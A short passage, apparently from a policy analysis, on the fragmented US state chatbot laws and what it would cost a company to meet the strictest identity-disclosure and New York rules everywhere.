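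Companies also have to track many different rules. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states and called the result "increasingly fragmented". A company could avoid most of the difficulty with identity disclosure by following the strictest rules everywhere, which would mean giving an opening notice, regular reminders and truthful answers. The notice and the answers would cost little, but there is not yet good evidence that frequent reminders help users. Applying New York's new restrictions everywhere would cost much more, because a company would have to redesign how its chatbot talks or check every user's age.
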